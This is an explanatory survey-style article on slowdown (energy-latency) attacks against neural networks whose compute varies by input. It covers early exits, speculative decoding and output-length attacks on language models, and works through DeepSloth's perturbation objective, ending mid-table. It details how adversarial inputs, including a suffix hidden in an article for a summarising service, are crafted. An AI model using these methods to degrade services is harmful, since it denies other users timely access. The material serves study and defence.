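# Slowdown attacks on neural networks whose compute depends on the input

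## Networks that vary their compute, and how slowing them is measured

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an answer by passing it through a stack of layers, each of which does a large amount of arithmetic. Many networks now do less arithmetic on easy inputs than on hard ones. Adaptive computation refers to designs in which the amount of work depends on the input. A slowdown attack is an input, or a change to the network itself, made to increase the compute, time or energy needed to get an answer. It is also called a latency attack, sponge attack or energy-latency attack. The first such attacks, around 2020 and 2021, targeted image classifiers and language systems such as machine translators. By 2026 researchers had extended them to large language models that reason at length before answering. The practical impact of these attacks remains in dispute.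 A slower model certainly raises its operator's costs, but whether anyone loses access to a service depends on much besides the model.

### Ways of doing less work

A conventional network does the same work for every input of a given size, because a layer's dimensions determine how many multiplications it performs. Kaplan (2026), in *One Size Does Not Fit All*, gives the example of a language model that runs all 28 of its layers for each token (a word or piece of a word), so a "the" inside a stock phrase takes as much computation as the last digit of a sum. However, *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, a survey of the field by Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), notes that some specialised chips skip multiplications by zero, so even a fixed network draws more energy on them when an input leaves fewer zeros. Some of the attacks known as sponge examples rely on this. Ordinary graphics processors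 mostly do not skip zeros.

Much of the compute that a fixed network uses is unnecessary. In *Shallow-Deep Networks*, Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018) attached small classifiers to image networks at six points, after roughly 15, 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90 percent of the full computation. These classifiers are called early exits because the network can stop at one and return its answer. For up to about 95 percent of images, at least one early exit gave the right answer. Stopping at the first sufficiently confident exit cut average compute by more than half on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (collections of tiny photographs in 10 and 100 classes) and by more than a quarter on the harder Tiny ImageNet.

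Exits add little arithmetic to an image network. Kaplan points out that the check takes more computation in a language model, because judging whether a token has settled requires a multiplication over the whole vocabulary. A network that checks every exit and takes none therefore does somewhat more work than the same network without exits.

Researchers have not settled how much compute early exit can save in language models. *River-LLM* (2026) puts the theoretical speed-up at 3.3-fold on Llama 3.2 1B, a small model, if each token may leave at its own depth, with a 6 percent drop in accuracy on school mathematics problems. That figure leaves out the time needed to decide when to exit and to fill in the stored intermediate results that the skipped layers never produced and that later tokens need. *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* (Wei, Du and colleagues, 2026)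 tested several generations of models with an idealised exit rule that can compare each layer's output with the final layer's in advance, and allowed accuracy to fall by about five points. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, Llama 2 7B could skip 4.7 percent of its layers, Llama 3 8B 0.18 percent and Qwen3 8B 0.10 percent. OpenAI's open-weight 20-billion-parameter model could skip the most, 7.3 percent.

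The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the *River-LLM* experiment used an exit layer trained for the purpose, while Wei and colleagues read answers directly from the layers of unmodified models. Still, an unmodified recent language model seems to save so little by exiting early that an attacker who prevented early exits would barely slow it down.

Some networks skip layers in the middle instead of stopping. Han, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamic Neural Networks*, describe the usual arrangement in a residual network, where each block adds a correction to what it receives. A small gate $G$ outputs 0 or 1 for each block $F$, so that the next layer receives

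$$x_{\ell+1} = G_\ell(x_\ell)\,F_\ell(x_\ell) + x_\ell,$$

and if the gate outputs 0 the hardware never runs the block. A mixture-of-experts network applies the same trick sideways: it holds many parallel sub-networks, the experts, and a router activates only a few of them for each token. Other designs shed parts of the input as they go, for instance vision models that drop image patches which contribute little to the answer.

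Speculative decoding reduces the number of passes a language model makes. Normally the model makes one complete pass per token. In speculative decoding, a drafter that uses little compute proposes several tokens, and the full model checks them all in one pass. The system keeps the drafted tokens up to the first mismatch, plus one token from the full model. The average number of tokens per pass is called the mean accepted length, and it doesn't account for the compute used in drafting and checking. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a processor for generating tokens, gives an example with a mean accepted length of 4.4. If every draft fails, the mean accepted length is 1.

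In *Only Accepted Tokens Count*, Ma, Afzal and colleagues (2026) tested five drafting schemes on 11 models and found that, for one user at a time, speculative decoding shortened the wait between tokens by a factor of 1.3 to 4.3. Even on ordinary text, with no attack, every drafter did worse on conversation than on code, and every trained drafter did worse on Romansh than on English.

The length of the output varies too. A generative model emits tokens until it produces an end-of-sequence token or reaches the output cap set by the operator. The architecture does not fix the length in advance, so an answer that would normally take ten tokens can grow to the cap. In an early-exit network, by contrast, the worst case is full depth plus the exit checks.

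### Exit criteria

An exit criterion is the rule that settles whether the network stops at a given exit. Each exit outputs a probability for every class, and the simplest criterion is confidence: take the highest of these probabilities and stop if it lies above a threshold. Kaya and colleagues used this rule. Teerapittayanon, McDanel and Kung (2017), in *BranchyNet*, used entropy instead,

$$H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c,$$

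which is zero when all the probability sits on one class and largest when the classes share it equally. The network stops if the entropy lies below the threshold for that exit.

With ten classes and natural logarithms, an even spread has a confidence of 0.1 and an entropy of 2.3. A prediction with 95 percent on one class and the rest spread evenly has an entropy of about 0.31. Teerapittayanon and colleagues set a threshold of 0.3 at the first exit of a 110-layer image network, so an input with that prediction would narrowly miss the exit if they also used natural logarithms. In that network, 41.5 percent of test images left at the first exit, 13.8 percent left at the second, and 44.7 percent went through the whole network, for a speed-up of 1.9 times. On handwritten digits, a much easier task, 94.3 percent of inputs left a smaller network at its first exit, and it ran about five times faster.

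A looser threshold saves more compute but causes more mistakes. Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020), who introduced the DeepSloth attack in *A Panda?*, tuned their thresholds on held-out images to use the exits as much as possible while keeping accuracy within 5 percent of the network's best in one setting and within 15 percent in another.

The patience rule uses only the top class at each layer, not its probability. In *BERT Loses Patience*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2020) put a classifier after every layer of a language model and counted how many times in a row a layer's top class matched the previous layer's. The network stopped when the count reached a preset number, the patience. They mostly used a patience of 6 on ALBERT, a compact 12-layer model, so seven successive classifiers had to agree and no input could leave before the seventh layer. The model ran 1.57 times faster, and its average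 score on a set of language tasks rose slightly, from 84.4 to 85.1. The confidence and entropy rules sped up the same model by a factor of about 1.9 but lost accuracy on nearly every task.

The attacker's task depends on the exit criterion. If the network exits based on confidence or entropy, the attacker has to flatten the class probabilities at every exit, because, as Hong and colleagues note, an even distribution has both the lowest confidence and the highest entropy. Flattening alone does not defeat a patience criterion, which depends only on which class ranks first, so the attacker has to keep the top class changing from exit to exit.

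Teerapittayanon and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues both measured the savings from early exit while running one input at a time. When a processor handles inputs in batches, the whole batch may have to wait for its slowest input before the next batch can start. Exiting early then saves less time, which leaves less saving for an attacker to remove.

### Attacks on correctness and attacks on availability

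Most research on attacking neural networks concerns making them give wrong answers. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, classifies such attacks as integrity violations. It classifies energy-latency attacks as availability breakdowns, which it defines as deliberate interference that disrupts the ability of other users or processes to get "timely and reliable access" to a system's services. Under this definition, someone who slows down only the answer to their own request has not caused an availability breakdown until the delay affects somebody else.

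A slowdown attack can leave the answer correct, often by design, so Gu and colleagues warn that monitoring only accuracy may miss it.

Attackers on image networks usually add a small change $v$, called a perturbation, to an ordinary image $x$. The most common bound on its size limits the largest change to any single pixel value. Hong and colleagues set that limit at 0.03, which is about 8 steps on the usual 255-step brightness scale and too little for a person to notice. Other bounds limit the sum of all the changes, or their overall length as a vector. A perturbation that works on many images is called a universal perturbation, and its advantage is that the attacker only has to compute it once.

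To find a perturbation the attacker needs a direction, and the gradient supplies it. For each pixel, the gradient tells whether a slight increase would raise or lower some chosen quantity $J$, and how strongly. The standard procedure repeats one step many times,

$$v \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_\epsilon\big(v + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_v J(x+v))\big),$$

which moves every pixel a small distance $\alpha$ in the direction that raises $J$ and then clips any change that exceeds the bound $\epsilon$. For an attack on correctness, $J$ is the network's error on the right label. For a slowdown, $J$ might be the uncertainty at all the exits together.

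Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues (2025) point out in *Energy-Latency Attacks* that many existing attacks on accuracy become slowdown attacks once the objective changes, although the attacker needs to know more about how the particular network saves computation. Adjusting the input by following the gradient suits images because pixel values vary continuously. Text is discrete, so attackers on language models have to search among possible replacements, using the gradient as a guide at most.

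An attacker needs a network's weights to compute gradients through it, and one who has them has full (white-box) access. An attacker with limited (black-box) access can send inputs and observe the answers or response times, or craft an input on a substitute model and hope it transfers, meaning that it has a similar effect on the real target. Some attackers have partial knowledge that falls between the two. Full access is the right assumption for testing how bad an attack can get, though a stranger attacking a commercial service is closer to having limited access.

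Most published evidence on energy-latency attacks, at least up to the survey by Brachemi Meftah and colleagues, comes from attackers with full access to the model. Of the 19 attacks the survey lists as working through the input alone, only three have a black-box version, and six more were built with full access but transfer to some other models. Vassilev and colleagues, however, describe energy-latency attacks as requiring only black-box access.

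The same idea appeared much earlier in computer security. *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks* (Crosby and Wallach, 2003) attacks the hash table, a data structure that spreads its entries over many short lists so that a program can find any one of them almost immediately. If an attacker picks entries that all land in the same list, the program must search that list for every insertion, and the total time for $n$ entries grows with $n^2$ instead of $n$. In about an hour, Crosby and Wallach computed some 100,000 colliding strings for each of two versions of the programming language Perl. Perl took almost two hours to load the strings, compared with 2 seconds for strings that did not collide. They also made the intrusion-detection system Bro drop up to 71 percent of its traffic by sending chosen network packets for six minutes, using less bandwidth than a dial-up modem.

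The same method added only 1.7 milliseconds per request to the Squid web cache. The Apache web server accepts at most 100 header fields per request by default, which kept $n$ too small for an earlier attack of the same type to matter. The attacker had to know the hash function, control the input and get enough of it accepted. A language model's output cap is the closest equivalent of Apache's limit.

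### The early-exit curve and efficacy

Hong and colleagues plot an early-exit curve to compare networks with different numbers of exits. The horizontal axis is the fraction of the network's full compute, and the vertical axis is the share of test inputs that have exited by that point. Efficacy is the area under the curve, which they estimate with the trapezoid rule, joining the points with straight lines and adding up the areas of the strips below. Efficacy is close to 1 if most inputs exit very early.

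Take a network with exits at 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent of full cost.

| Exit (share of full cost) | Inputs leaving here | Inputs gone so far | Inputs gone so far, under a complete slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 40% | 40% | 0% |
| 50% | 30% | 70% | 0% |
| 75% | 20% | 90% | 0% |
| 100% | 10% | 100% | 100% |

The average compute is 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.5, half that of a fixed network. The efficacy is the area under a curve that rises from zero through 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1. The four strips under the curve are each 0.25 wide, with average heights of 0.2, 0.55, 0.8 and 0.95, so the efficacy is 0.625.

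If an attacker forces every input through the whole network, the average compute doubles to 1. The efficacy falls to 0 or 0.125, depending on whether the jump at the last exit counts. Hong and colleagues assign 0 to a network that never uses its early exits, which amounts to leaving the jump out. With 14 evenly spaced exits, the two values differ by about 0.04.

For evenly spaced exits, efficacy (the trapezoid area) is always one minus the average compute, as a fraction of the full network's, plus half the spacing between exits (here 1 − 0.5 + 0.125). Having fewer exits therefore raises it slightly. The same loss of efficacy can mean different slowdowns. If all inputs left at the 25 percent exit, efficacy would be 0.875, and a complete attack would remove all of it, as in the worked example, but the work would increase fourfold instead of twofold. To work out how much an attack that "reduces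 efficacy by 100 percent" would add to the bill, an operator also needs to know the average compute before the attack.

### The amplification factor and its units

The amplification factor gives that missing number: the cost of an attacked input divided by the cost of a comparable ordinary one. Gu and colleagues write it, for any measure of cost $M$, as

$$AF_M(x^{\mathrm{adv}}) = \frac{M(x^{\mathrm{adv}})}{\mathrm{median}_{x_0 \in B}\, M(x_0)},$$

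where $B$ is a set of ordinary inputs, fixed beforehand, that run on the same model and hardware with the same settings, batch size and load. If the attack starts from a particular image or prompt, the clean original goes in the denominator instead.

A slowdown factor can depend heavily on its denominator. An attack that adds 1,000 tokens has a factor of 101 against a ten-token answer but only 3 against a 500-token one. Some papers divide by something other than the baseline. The 1.5 to 5-fold amplification often quoted for DeepSloth is the victim's added delay divided by the time the attacker spent computing the perturbation. This ratio is useful, but it is a poor measure of how much slower the victim became.

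Slowdown factors measured in operations, time and energy cannot be converted into one another, because arithmetic and memory reads take different amounts of time and energy. Generating text consists mostly of reading the model's weights from memory. Ma and colleagues measured that an H100, a common data-centre processor, can do about 316 arithmetic operations in the time it takes to read one byte, while generating text for a single user needs only about 10 per byte, so the arithmetic units mostly sit idle. An attack that multiplied the operations without adding memory reads could therefore leave the running time almost unchanged. Energy use also depends mostly on memory reads. On a closely related chip, reading one byte takes about 93 picojoules and a 16-bit operation about 0.5.

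The time per token also depends on the batch size. When Ma and colleagues raised the batch from 1 request to 32, the wait between a user's tokens grew by 9 to 34 percent on conventional models. On mixture-of-experts models it grew 2.5 to 4-fold, because each added request uses experts that the others had not loaded. Speculative decoding saves less energy per token as the batch grows. On Qwen3 14B the best drafter saved 54 percent for a single request and 18 percent at a batch of 64, since batching had already spread the energy used to read the weights over many users. An attack that exactly cancelled the saving would thus have an energy factor of about 2.2 for a single request and about 1.2 at a batch of 64, with the same model and drafter.

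An attack on a shared server may delay other people's requests waiting in the same queue, so measuring only the attacked request, even in the right unit, can miss the damage. Gu and colleagues therefore ask for further measurements of ordinary users' response times during the attack, including the slowest 5 and 1 percent, and of the number of useful requests the server still completes per second.

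## Upper limits on the damage, by calculation

For most slowdown attacks, an operator can calculate the worst possible damage before anyone builds the attack. The operator divides the compute used by the most demanding path through the system by the compute used by an ordinary request. The result is an upper limit on the amplification factor. Experiments are needed to show whether an attacker can find inputs that come near this limit.

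### Ceilings by design

The worst case for an early-exit network is one pass through the full network plus the cost of every exit classifier. If ordinary inputs use on average a share $\bar c$ of the full network's compute, and the exit classifiers together add a share $e$, the ceiling is

$$\frac{1+e}{\bar c}.$$

For a network that uses half its full compute on average, with exits that add 2 percent, this gives a maximum slowdown of 2.04 times. Ignoring the small term $e$, the maximum slowdown equals the speed-up that the exits normally provide. The 110-layer image network of Teerapittayanon and colleagues ran 1.9 times faster with exits, so an attack can slow it by a factor of about 1.9. *BERT Lost Patience Won't Be Robust to Adversarial Slowdown* reports that early exits usually make language models two to three times faster, so their maximum slowdown is also two to three times. These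 figures are averages, and an attack can slow a single easy input by more. An input that would have exited after a tenth of the network can take ten times as long.

The same reasoning covers networks that skip layers or drop parts of the input, where the worst case is running the full network plus the gates. A mixture-of-experts network that activates the same number of experts for every token does a fixed amount of arithmetic per token, but an attacker can still slow it down by sending most tokens to a few experts. If the experts sit on eight processors that normally share the work evenly, sending every token to one processor makes that stage take up to eight times as long, while the other seven sit idle.

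The upper limit is much higher for attacks that lengthen the output. If a translator ordinarily answers in 20 tokens and the output cap is 512, an attack can make the answer up to 25.6 times as long. If the operator lowers the cap to 40, an attack can only double the length. Gu and colleagues therefore attribute the factors reported for attacks that reach the cap largely to the operator's settings. Caps far above the usual length are common among public translation models. The ratio of token counts only roughly matches the ratio of running times, because later tokens can take longer to generate than early ones and the model also spends time reading the prompt.

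For speculative decoding, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, derived the speed-up from three quantities: the probability $\alpha$ that the full model accepts a drafted token, the number $\gamma$ of tokens drafted per pass, and the time $c$ the drafter needs per token, as a fraction of one full-model pass. If every token has the same, independent chance of acceptance, the mean accepted length is

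$$L = \frac{1-\alpha^{\gamma+1}}{1-\alpha},$$

and the speed-up over plain decoding is $L/(1+\gamma c)$. With $\alpha = 0.8$, $\gamma = 5$ and $c = 0.05$, each pass yields 3.69 tokens and the speed-up is 2.95.

If an attacker gets every draft rejected, each pass yields one token but takes as long as before, so the request takes 3.69 times as long as usual, which is exactly the mean accepted length. It takes $1+\gamma c = 1.25$ times as long as plain decoding, because the time spent drafting is wasted. Leviathan and colleagues found $c$ below 0.05 in all their experiments, so the waste would usually be smaller. They also point out that the full model never makes more passes than in plain decoding, whatever the drafter proposes.

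An attack can do damage without getting every draft rejected. Halving $\alpha$ from 0.8 to 0.4 cuts the mean accepted length from 3.69 to 1.66, and below an $\alpha$ of about 0.2, speculation in this example is slower than plain decoding. *Online Speculative Decoding* (2023) also warns that low acceptance can cause a net slowdown, and *Speedbumps* (Jones, Yuan and Maffeis, 2026) reports that some of its attacks caused one when the model sampled its tokens at random.

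The time formula assumes that the processor can check all the drafted tokens in parallel without extra delay. The worst-case increase in arithmetic is larger than the increase in time. With $\gamma = 5$ and no accepted drafts, the full model evaluates six positions for each token it keeps, so it does six times the operations of plain decoding. A processor with idle arithmetic units can do most of this extra work without slowing down, but a fully loaded one may not.

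Jones and colleagues note that the effects of an attack on drafting and an attack on length may multiply, since one raises the compute per token and the other the number of tokens. In the examples above, the product would be about 94. But an attacker might struggle to get both effects from one input, because some length attacks make the model repeat itself, and repeated text is easy to draft.

### Proofs of a lower ceiling

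The upper limit on compute might be lower than a full pass if inputs could be proved to always exit by a certain depth. Püttschneider, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Optimal Control Foundation of Early Exits*, prove a similar result for training examples in residual networks whose exits and final layer are trained together. Their training objective adds up the losses (average errors) at all the exits, each with weight $\gamma$ (here a training setting, unrelated to drafting). They assume that some infinitely deep network could make the loss at block $k$ shrink at least as fast as $\beta\rho^k$, with $\rho$ below 1. The sum of such losses stays below a fixed limit however deep the network is, so a well-trained network's total cannot exceed a constant $\bar J$. Each exit with a loss above $\varepsilon$ adds at least $\gamma\varepsilon$ to that total, so there can be at most $\bar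 J/(\gamma\varepsilon)$ such exits. From this they derive a threshold, for both the confidence and the entropy rule, at which every training example leaves within a fixed number of exits.

The guarantee covers only the training examples, not attacked images, even those made from training examples. The bound can also be very loose. With ten classes, a blind guess has a loss of 2.3. If the loss halves at every block, $\gamma = 1$ and training is perfect, then $\bar J$ is 6.9, and up to 69 exits could have a loss above 0.1. The deepest network in the paper's experiments has 54 blocks, so the theorem would rule out nothing in this case. In practice the networks did much better, and their training accuracy levelled off within 30 blocks.

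Elboher, Raviv and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Efficiency and Safety*, come closer to a bound on attacked inputs. They use a solver that analyses all inputs within a small distance of a given image at once. At each exit, it searches for a nearby input whose confidence in the original class falls below the threshold. If it proves there is none, every input in that neighbourhood stops at that exit or earlier. They wanted to prove that the answer stays correct, but the same check also gives an upper limit on the compute. On an 18-layer residual network, 39 of the images they verified as robust ordinarily left at the first exit, and for 37 of these the solver showed that all nearby inputs would too.

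The solver succeeds only when the neighbourhoods are small. On CIFAR-100 it verified 14 of 25 images when the allowed change was 0.001, and none at 0.01, a third of the limit that Hong and colleagues allowed for DeepSloth. Successful checks on the 18-layer CIFAR-10 network took 43 seconds on average, far too long to run on every incoming image. Neither paper proves that a network keeps any of its average saving under attack, so the compute for a full pass remains the safe figure for planning.

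### Taking back a saving

These limits suggest a reason not to worry much. An attack on early exits can at most make the network run in full, as a fixed network does for every input. Even a complete attack leaves the operator no worse off than before adopting exits, apart from the small amount of compute the exit checks use. Gu and colleagues apply this reasoning to speculative decoding, where rejecting every draft removes the speed-up but need not make the model slower than it was without drafting. If wasted drafting does make it slower, the operator can switch speculation off.

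The argument does not apply to output length. The equivalent of a fixed network would be a translator that always wrote 512 tokens, and nobody runs one that way, so the attacker adds compute that the operator would never otherwise have used.

For exits and drafting, the comparison with a fixed network is weak because the operator may no longer be able to run one. Hong and colleagues stress that an attack can push a system past the strict limits that many applications place on response time and resources. An operator whose model uses half its full compute on average may have bought 10 processors where a fixed network would need 20. Designers also set deadlines and choose batteries to suit the average. Where a small device runs the first layers and a cloud server runs the rest, each missed exit also adds communication with the server, so the maximum increase in time can be far larger than the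 maximum increase in compute. The operator is no worse off than with a fixed network only if they kept enough capacity to run one, in which case they gave up much of the saving.

### From a slow stage to a missed deadline

A neural network is often one stage among several, such as reading a sensor, running the model and acting on the answer. Gu and colleagues give the standard formula for how far the other stages dilute an attack. If the attacked stage ordinarily takes a share $f$ of the total time and becomes $A$ times slower, the whole becomes slower by a factor of

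$$1 + f(A-1).$$

The formula gives 3.7 for $f = 0.3$ and $A = 10$, and 1.3 for the same $f$ and $A = 2$, the upper limit for the early-exit network above. It assumes that the stages run one after another and that the other stages don't change. A stage that runs alongside a longer one adds no delay until it becomes the longest.

SlowTrack, an attack on camera systems for self-driving cars, slowed the tracking stage by an average factor of 453.8 and the whole camera pipeline by 28.4. These figures fit the formula if tracking ordinarily took about 6 percent of the pipeline's time.

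The formula also works for energy. Suppose a battery-powered sensor uses 40 percent of its energy to run the neural network, and its battery is expected to last a year. An attack that permanently doubles the network's energy use multiplies the sensor's total energy use by 1.4, so the battery lasts about eight and a half months.

A deadline $D$ turns the formula into a threshold. If the whole system ordinarily takes a time $T$, the attack causes a miss only if $T\,[1+f(A-1)]$ exceeds $D$, and solving for $A$ gives

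$$A > 1 + \frac{D/T - 1}{f}.$$

A system that normally takes 100 milliseconds, 30 of them in the model, will miss a 200-millisecond deadline only if the model takes more than 4.3 times as long as usual. If early exits normally halve the model's running time, an attack that removes the whole saving would bring the total to 130 milliseconds, which meets that deadline but would miss one of 120. Inputs that already take longer than average need a smaller slowdown to miss the deadline. If the operator enforces the deadline with a timeout, the system returns no answer instead of a late one.

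### Queues

On a shared server, the attacked request also holds up everybody behind it. The simplest textbook model of a queue has one server that handles one request at a time, with random arrivals and randomly varying service times. If $\lambda$ requests arrive per second and each takes $s$ seconds on average, a request spends

$$W = \frac{s}{1-\lambda s}$$

seconds in the system, waiting included. Six requests a second at 0.1 seconds each keep the server busy 60 percent of the time, and $W$ is 0.25 seconds.

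Now suppose a quarter of these requests take three times as long to process. The average service time rises to 0.15 seconds, the server is busy 90 percent of the time, and $W$ becomes 1.5 seconds, six times its earlier value, although the work has grown by only half. This approximation ignores the added variance from mixing short and long requests, and including it raises $W$ to about 1.95 seconds. An ordinary request still needs only 0.1 seconds of service, but it now waits about 1.8 seconds first. Under the NIST taxonomy, this delay to other users counts as an availability breakdown.

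The queue grows without limit once work arrives faster than the server can finish it. If an attacker slows a share $p$ of the existing requests by a factor $A$, the threshold is $\lambda s\,[1+p(A-1)] = 1$. An attacker who sends extra requests instead has to fill the 0.4 seconds of spare capacity in each second. The table gives both thresholds for the example server, assuming the whole service time grows by the factor $A$.

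| Attack, at its ceiling | Factor $A$ | Share of existing requests to slow | Or extra requests per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary requests in bulk) | 1 | cannot overload | 4 |
| Early exit, half the cost saved | 2 | 67% | 2 |
| Speculative decoding, 3.69 tokens per pass | 3.69 | 25% | 1.1 |
| Output length, 512 against 20 tokens | 25.6 | 2.7% | 0.16 |

Doubling the processing time of existing requests cannot overload a server that is normally busy less than half the time, even if the attack slows every request. A small increase can overload a server that is already near full capacity, as Gu and colleagues report for GateDrain, an attack on a shared cloud queue. Real language model servers process many requests at once and limit their queues, so when overloaded they may refuse requests instead of making them wait indefinitely.

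### What the attacker pays

Hong and colleagues describe the aim of a slowdown attack as making the victim do more work than the attacker. Gu and colleagues separate the resources an attacker uses once to develop an attack from those used for each delivery, and they include failed attempts in the total.

Unless the attacker uses a smaller substitute model, crafting a new perturbation for each image by following the gradient takes more compute than the victim can waste on that image. Each gradient step runs the image forwards through nearly the whole network and then backwards, whereas the victim runs at most one forward pass. DeepSloth needs about 2 milliseconds per input. A gradient-based attack can still waste more than it uses if the slowdown triggers something that takes more resources, such as a trip over the network, or if one perturbation works on many images.

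An attacker can make up for the compute used to craft an input by reusing it. Engorgio, an attack that lengthens a language model's output, takes about 165 seconds on one H100 processor to craft a prompt for a 7-billion-parameter model. If each use then takes 5 extra seconds of the victim's processor time, 33 uses match the time the attacker needed to craft the prompt. Reusable attacks tend to be weaker. Gu and colleagues attacked spiking networks, which compute with brief pulses. Crafting an attack for each input took about four minutes in one task and raised the number of operations 1.5 to 2.6 times. A single mask for all inputs took about a minute to compute, but raised the number of operations by only 9 to 24 percent.

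A user who pays by the token also pays at least part of the cost of the extra tokens in a length attack. Rejected drafts don't add to the bill, because the number of tokens stays the same, so the operator pays for them. The attacker may also not have to send the input. Jones and colleagues describe a news publisher who hides a suffix in an article, which a summarising service then processes whenever a reader asks for a summary. The researchers optimise one suffix per task and reuse it unchanged on new inputs.

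Gu and colleagues accept ratios of attacker cost to victim cost only when both are in a common unit, such as money. They also caution against dismissing an expensive attack on a safety-critical system, because someone who wants to delay one action by one vehicle may be willing to spend far more than the computation is worth.

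## Full-access experiments on image classifiers with early exits

The worst case for an early-exit network follows from its design, but an attacker still has to find inputs that cause it. Hong and colleagues were the first to look for such inputs on image classifiers with several exits, with their attack DeepSloth, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2021. They assumed an attacker with full access, who knows the weights and training data. This attacker might, for example, compromise a camera and alter each picture slightly before the network receives it.

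### Why attacks on accuracy leave the exits working

Before designing a new attack, Hong and colleagues tested whether existing attacks, which are designed to cause wrong answers, already slow these networks down. The standard one, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats the small gradient step described earlier to raise the error at the network's final output. On a VGG-16 network with 14 exits, PGD cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 89 to 29 percent but barely changed efficacy, which went from 0.77 to 0.79.

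They also tried PGD-avg and PGD-max, which adapt PGD to multi-exit networks by taking the errors at all the exits into account, and a universal perturbation designed to cause errors. Each cell gives efficacy, then accuracy, on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | VGG-16 | ResNet-56 | MobileNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 / 89% | 0.52 / 87% | 0.83 / 87% |
| PGD-avg | 0.85 / 10% | 0.82 / 1% | 0.93 / 3% |
| PGD-max | 0.81 / 27% | 0.70 / 6% | 0.89 / 12% |
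| Universal | 0.71 / 68% | 0.55 / 44% | 0.77 / 60% |

Most of these attacks raised efficacy, so the attacked images left the network sooner than the clean ones. ResNet-56 has an exit at each of its 27 blocks. If the blocks take about equal amounts of compute, it used half its full compute on clean images and about a fifth under PGD-avg. PGD-avg also made it misclassify 99 percent of the images.

The reason is that an attack on accuracy maximises the error on the correct class $y$, which is $-\log p_y$. If an exit spreads its probability evenly over ten classes, the correct one gets 0.1 and the error is 2.3. If the exit puts 99 percent on a wrong class and 0.1 percent on the correct one, the error is 6.9. The gradient steps therefore move the exit past uncertainty to a confident mistake, which meets an exit criterion based on confidence or entropy as readily as a confident correct answer does.

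Hong and colleagues also point out that plain PGD optimises only the final output, and argue that it leaves the early layers mostly intact, so images still leave at the early exits. Their results suggest that this explanation is incomplete. With an efficacy of 0.79, VGG-16 used about a quarter of its full compute on average, so at most about a quarter of the images can have run through the whole network. But it misclassified 71 percent of all the images. Many of the wrong answers must have come from early exits, which means that PGD disturbed the early layers enough to change what they predicted.

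Haque and Yang (2023), in *Dynamic Neural Network is All You Need*, found the same result on the same three types of network. They crafted attack images on a network without exits and fed them to its early-exit version. For more than 77 percent of these images, the predicted class had already changed at the first exit.

They also counted how many exits later the attacked images left, and concluded that attacks on accuracy do not reduce efficiency significantly, though there were exceptions. With FGSM, a one-step attack, 25 to 37 percent of CIFAR-10 images on MobileNet and VGG-16 left more than one exit later than before the attack, and on CIFAR-100 the share was above 45 percent. FGSM slowed the networks more than PGD did. Haque and Yang attribute such differences to confidence, because attacked images that end up with low confidence leave later.

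The importance of a delay of two or three exits, which Haque and Yang regard as minor, depends on how much compute the network normally saves. In a network with 14 evenly spaced exits that normally uses a quarter of its compute, leaving two exits later raises the compute for that image by more than half. An attack on accuracy can thus slow a sizeable minority of images by accident, but it is an unreliable way to cause slowdowns.

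### The DeepSloth objective

DeepSloth keeps the PGD procedure and changes the quantity it optimises. Hong and colleagues choose a target distribution $\bar y$ that gives each of the $m$ classes the same probability, $1/m$, and push the output of every early exit towards it at once. One step of the attack is

$$v^{t+1} = \Pi_{\|v\|_\infty<\epsilon}\Big(v^t - \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\Big(\nabla_v \sum_{x\in D'}\ \sum_{0<i<K}\mathcal{L}\big(F_i(x+v),\,\bar y\big)\Big)\Big).$$

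Here $v^t$ is the perturbation after $t$ steps, $x$ is an image, and $F_i(x+v)$ is the list of class probabilities at exit $i$ for the perturbed image. $K$ is the number of exits, counting the final output. The inner sum leaves out the final output because an input that reaches it has already used the full compute. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is the cross-entropy, which measures how far the exit's probabilities are from the target. The gradient $\nabla_v$, the sign function and the step size $\alpha$ work as in the standard procedure, and the projection $\Pi$ still clips changes to the bound $\epsilon$. $D'$ is the set of images that the perturbation has to work on, which may contain only one.

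The paper prints a plus sign before $\alpha$. With cross-entropy as the loss, a plus would push the outputs away from the target, so the minus sign here follows the paper's description of the attack.

For a uniform target the loss at one exit is

$$\mathcal{L}(p,\bar y) = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{c}\log p_c,$$

which is smallest, at $\log m$, when all the classes have equal probability. With ten classes the minimum is 2.3, and an exit that puts 95 percent on one class and spreads the rest evenly has a loss of about 4.7. Exits turn a raw score for each class into probabilities, and the derivative of the loss with respect to the score of class $c$ is $p_c - 1/m$. In the example this is +0.85 for the leading class and about −0.09 for each of the others, so a step that lowers the loss pulls the leader down and lifts the rest.

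A uniform output has the lowest possible confidence and the highest possible entropy, so an attack can use it as the target against both exit criteria. The output doesn't have to become uniform, because the network continues to its next layers whenever confidence is below the threshold or entropy is above it.

The attack is difficult because one small change to the image has to work against all the early exits at once, and ResNet-56 has 26 of them. Even so, it needed little tuning. Hong and colleagues used 30 steps of 0.002, just enough for a pixel to cross the whole permitted range from −0.03 to +0.03. Crafting perturbations for all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images took 44 seconds on one V100, a data-centre graphics processor, compared with 38 seconds for plain PGD and 475 for PGD-max.

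### Results with full access

Hong and colleagues attacked four networks. Three were ordinary image classifiers, VGG-16, ResNet-56 and MobileNet, to which they had added an exit at every block using the method of Kaya and colleagues. These three stop based on confidence. The fourth, MSDNet, was designed for early exits, has six of them, and stops based on entropy. The images came from CIFAR-10 and the harder Tiny ImageNet.

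The table gives efficacy, then accuracy, for the stricter of the two threshold settings, in which early exits may lower accuracy by at most 5 percent of the network's best. The last two columns give results for perturbations that the attacker reuses on many images.

| Data and network | No attack | DeepSloth, one image | DeepSloth, all images | DeepSloth, one class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
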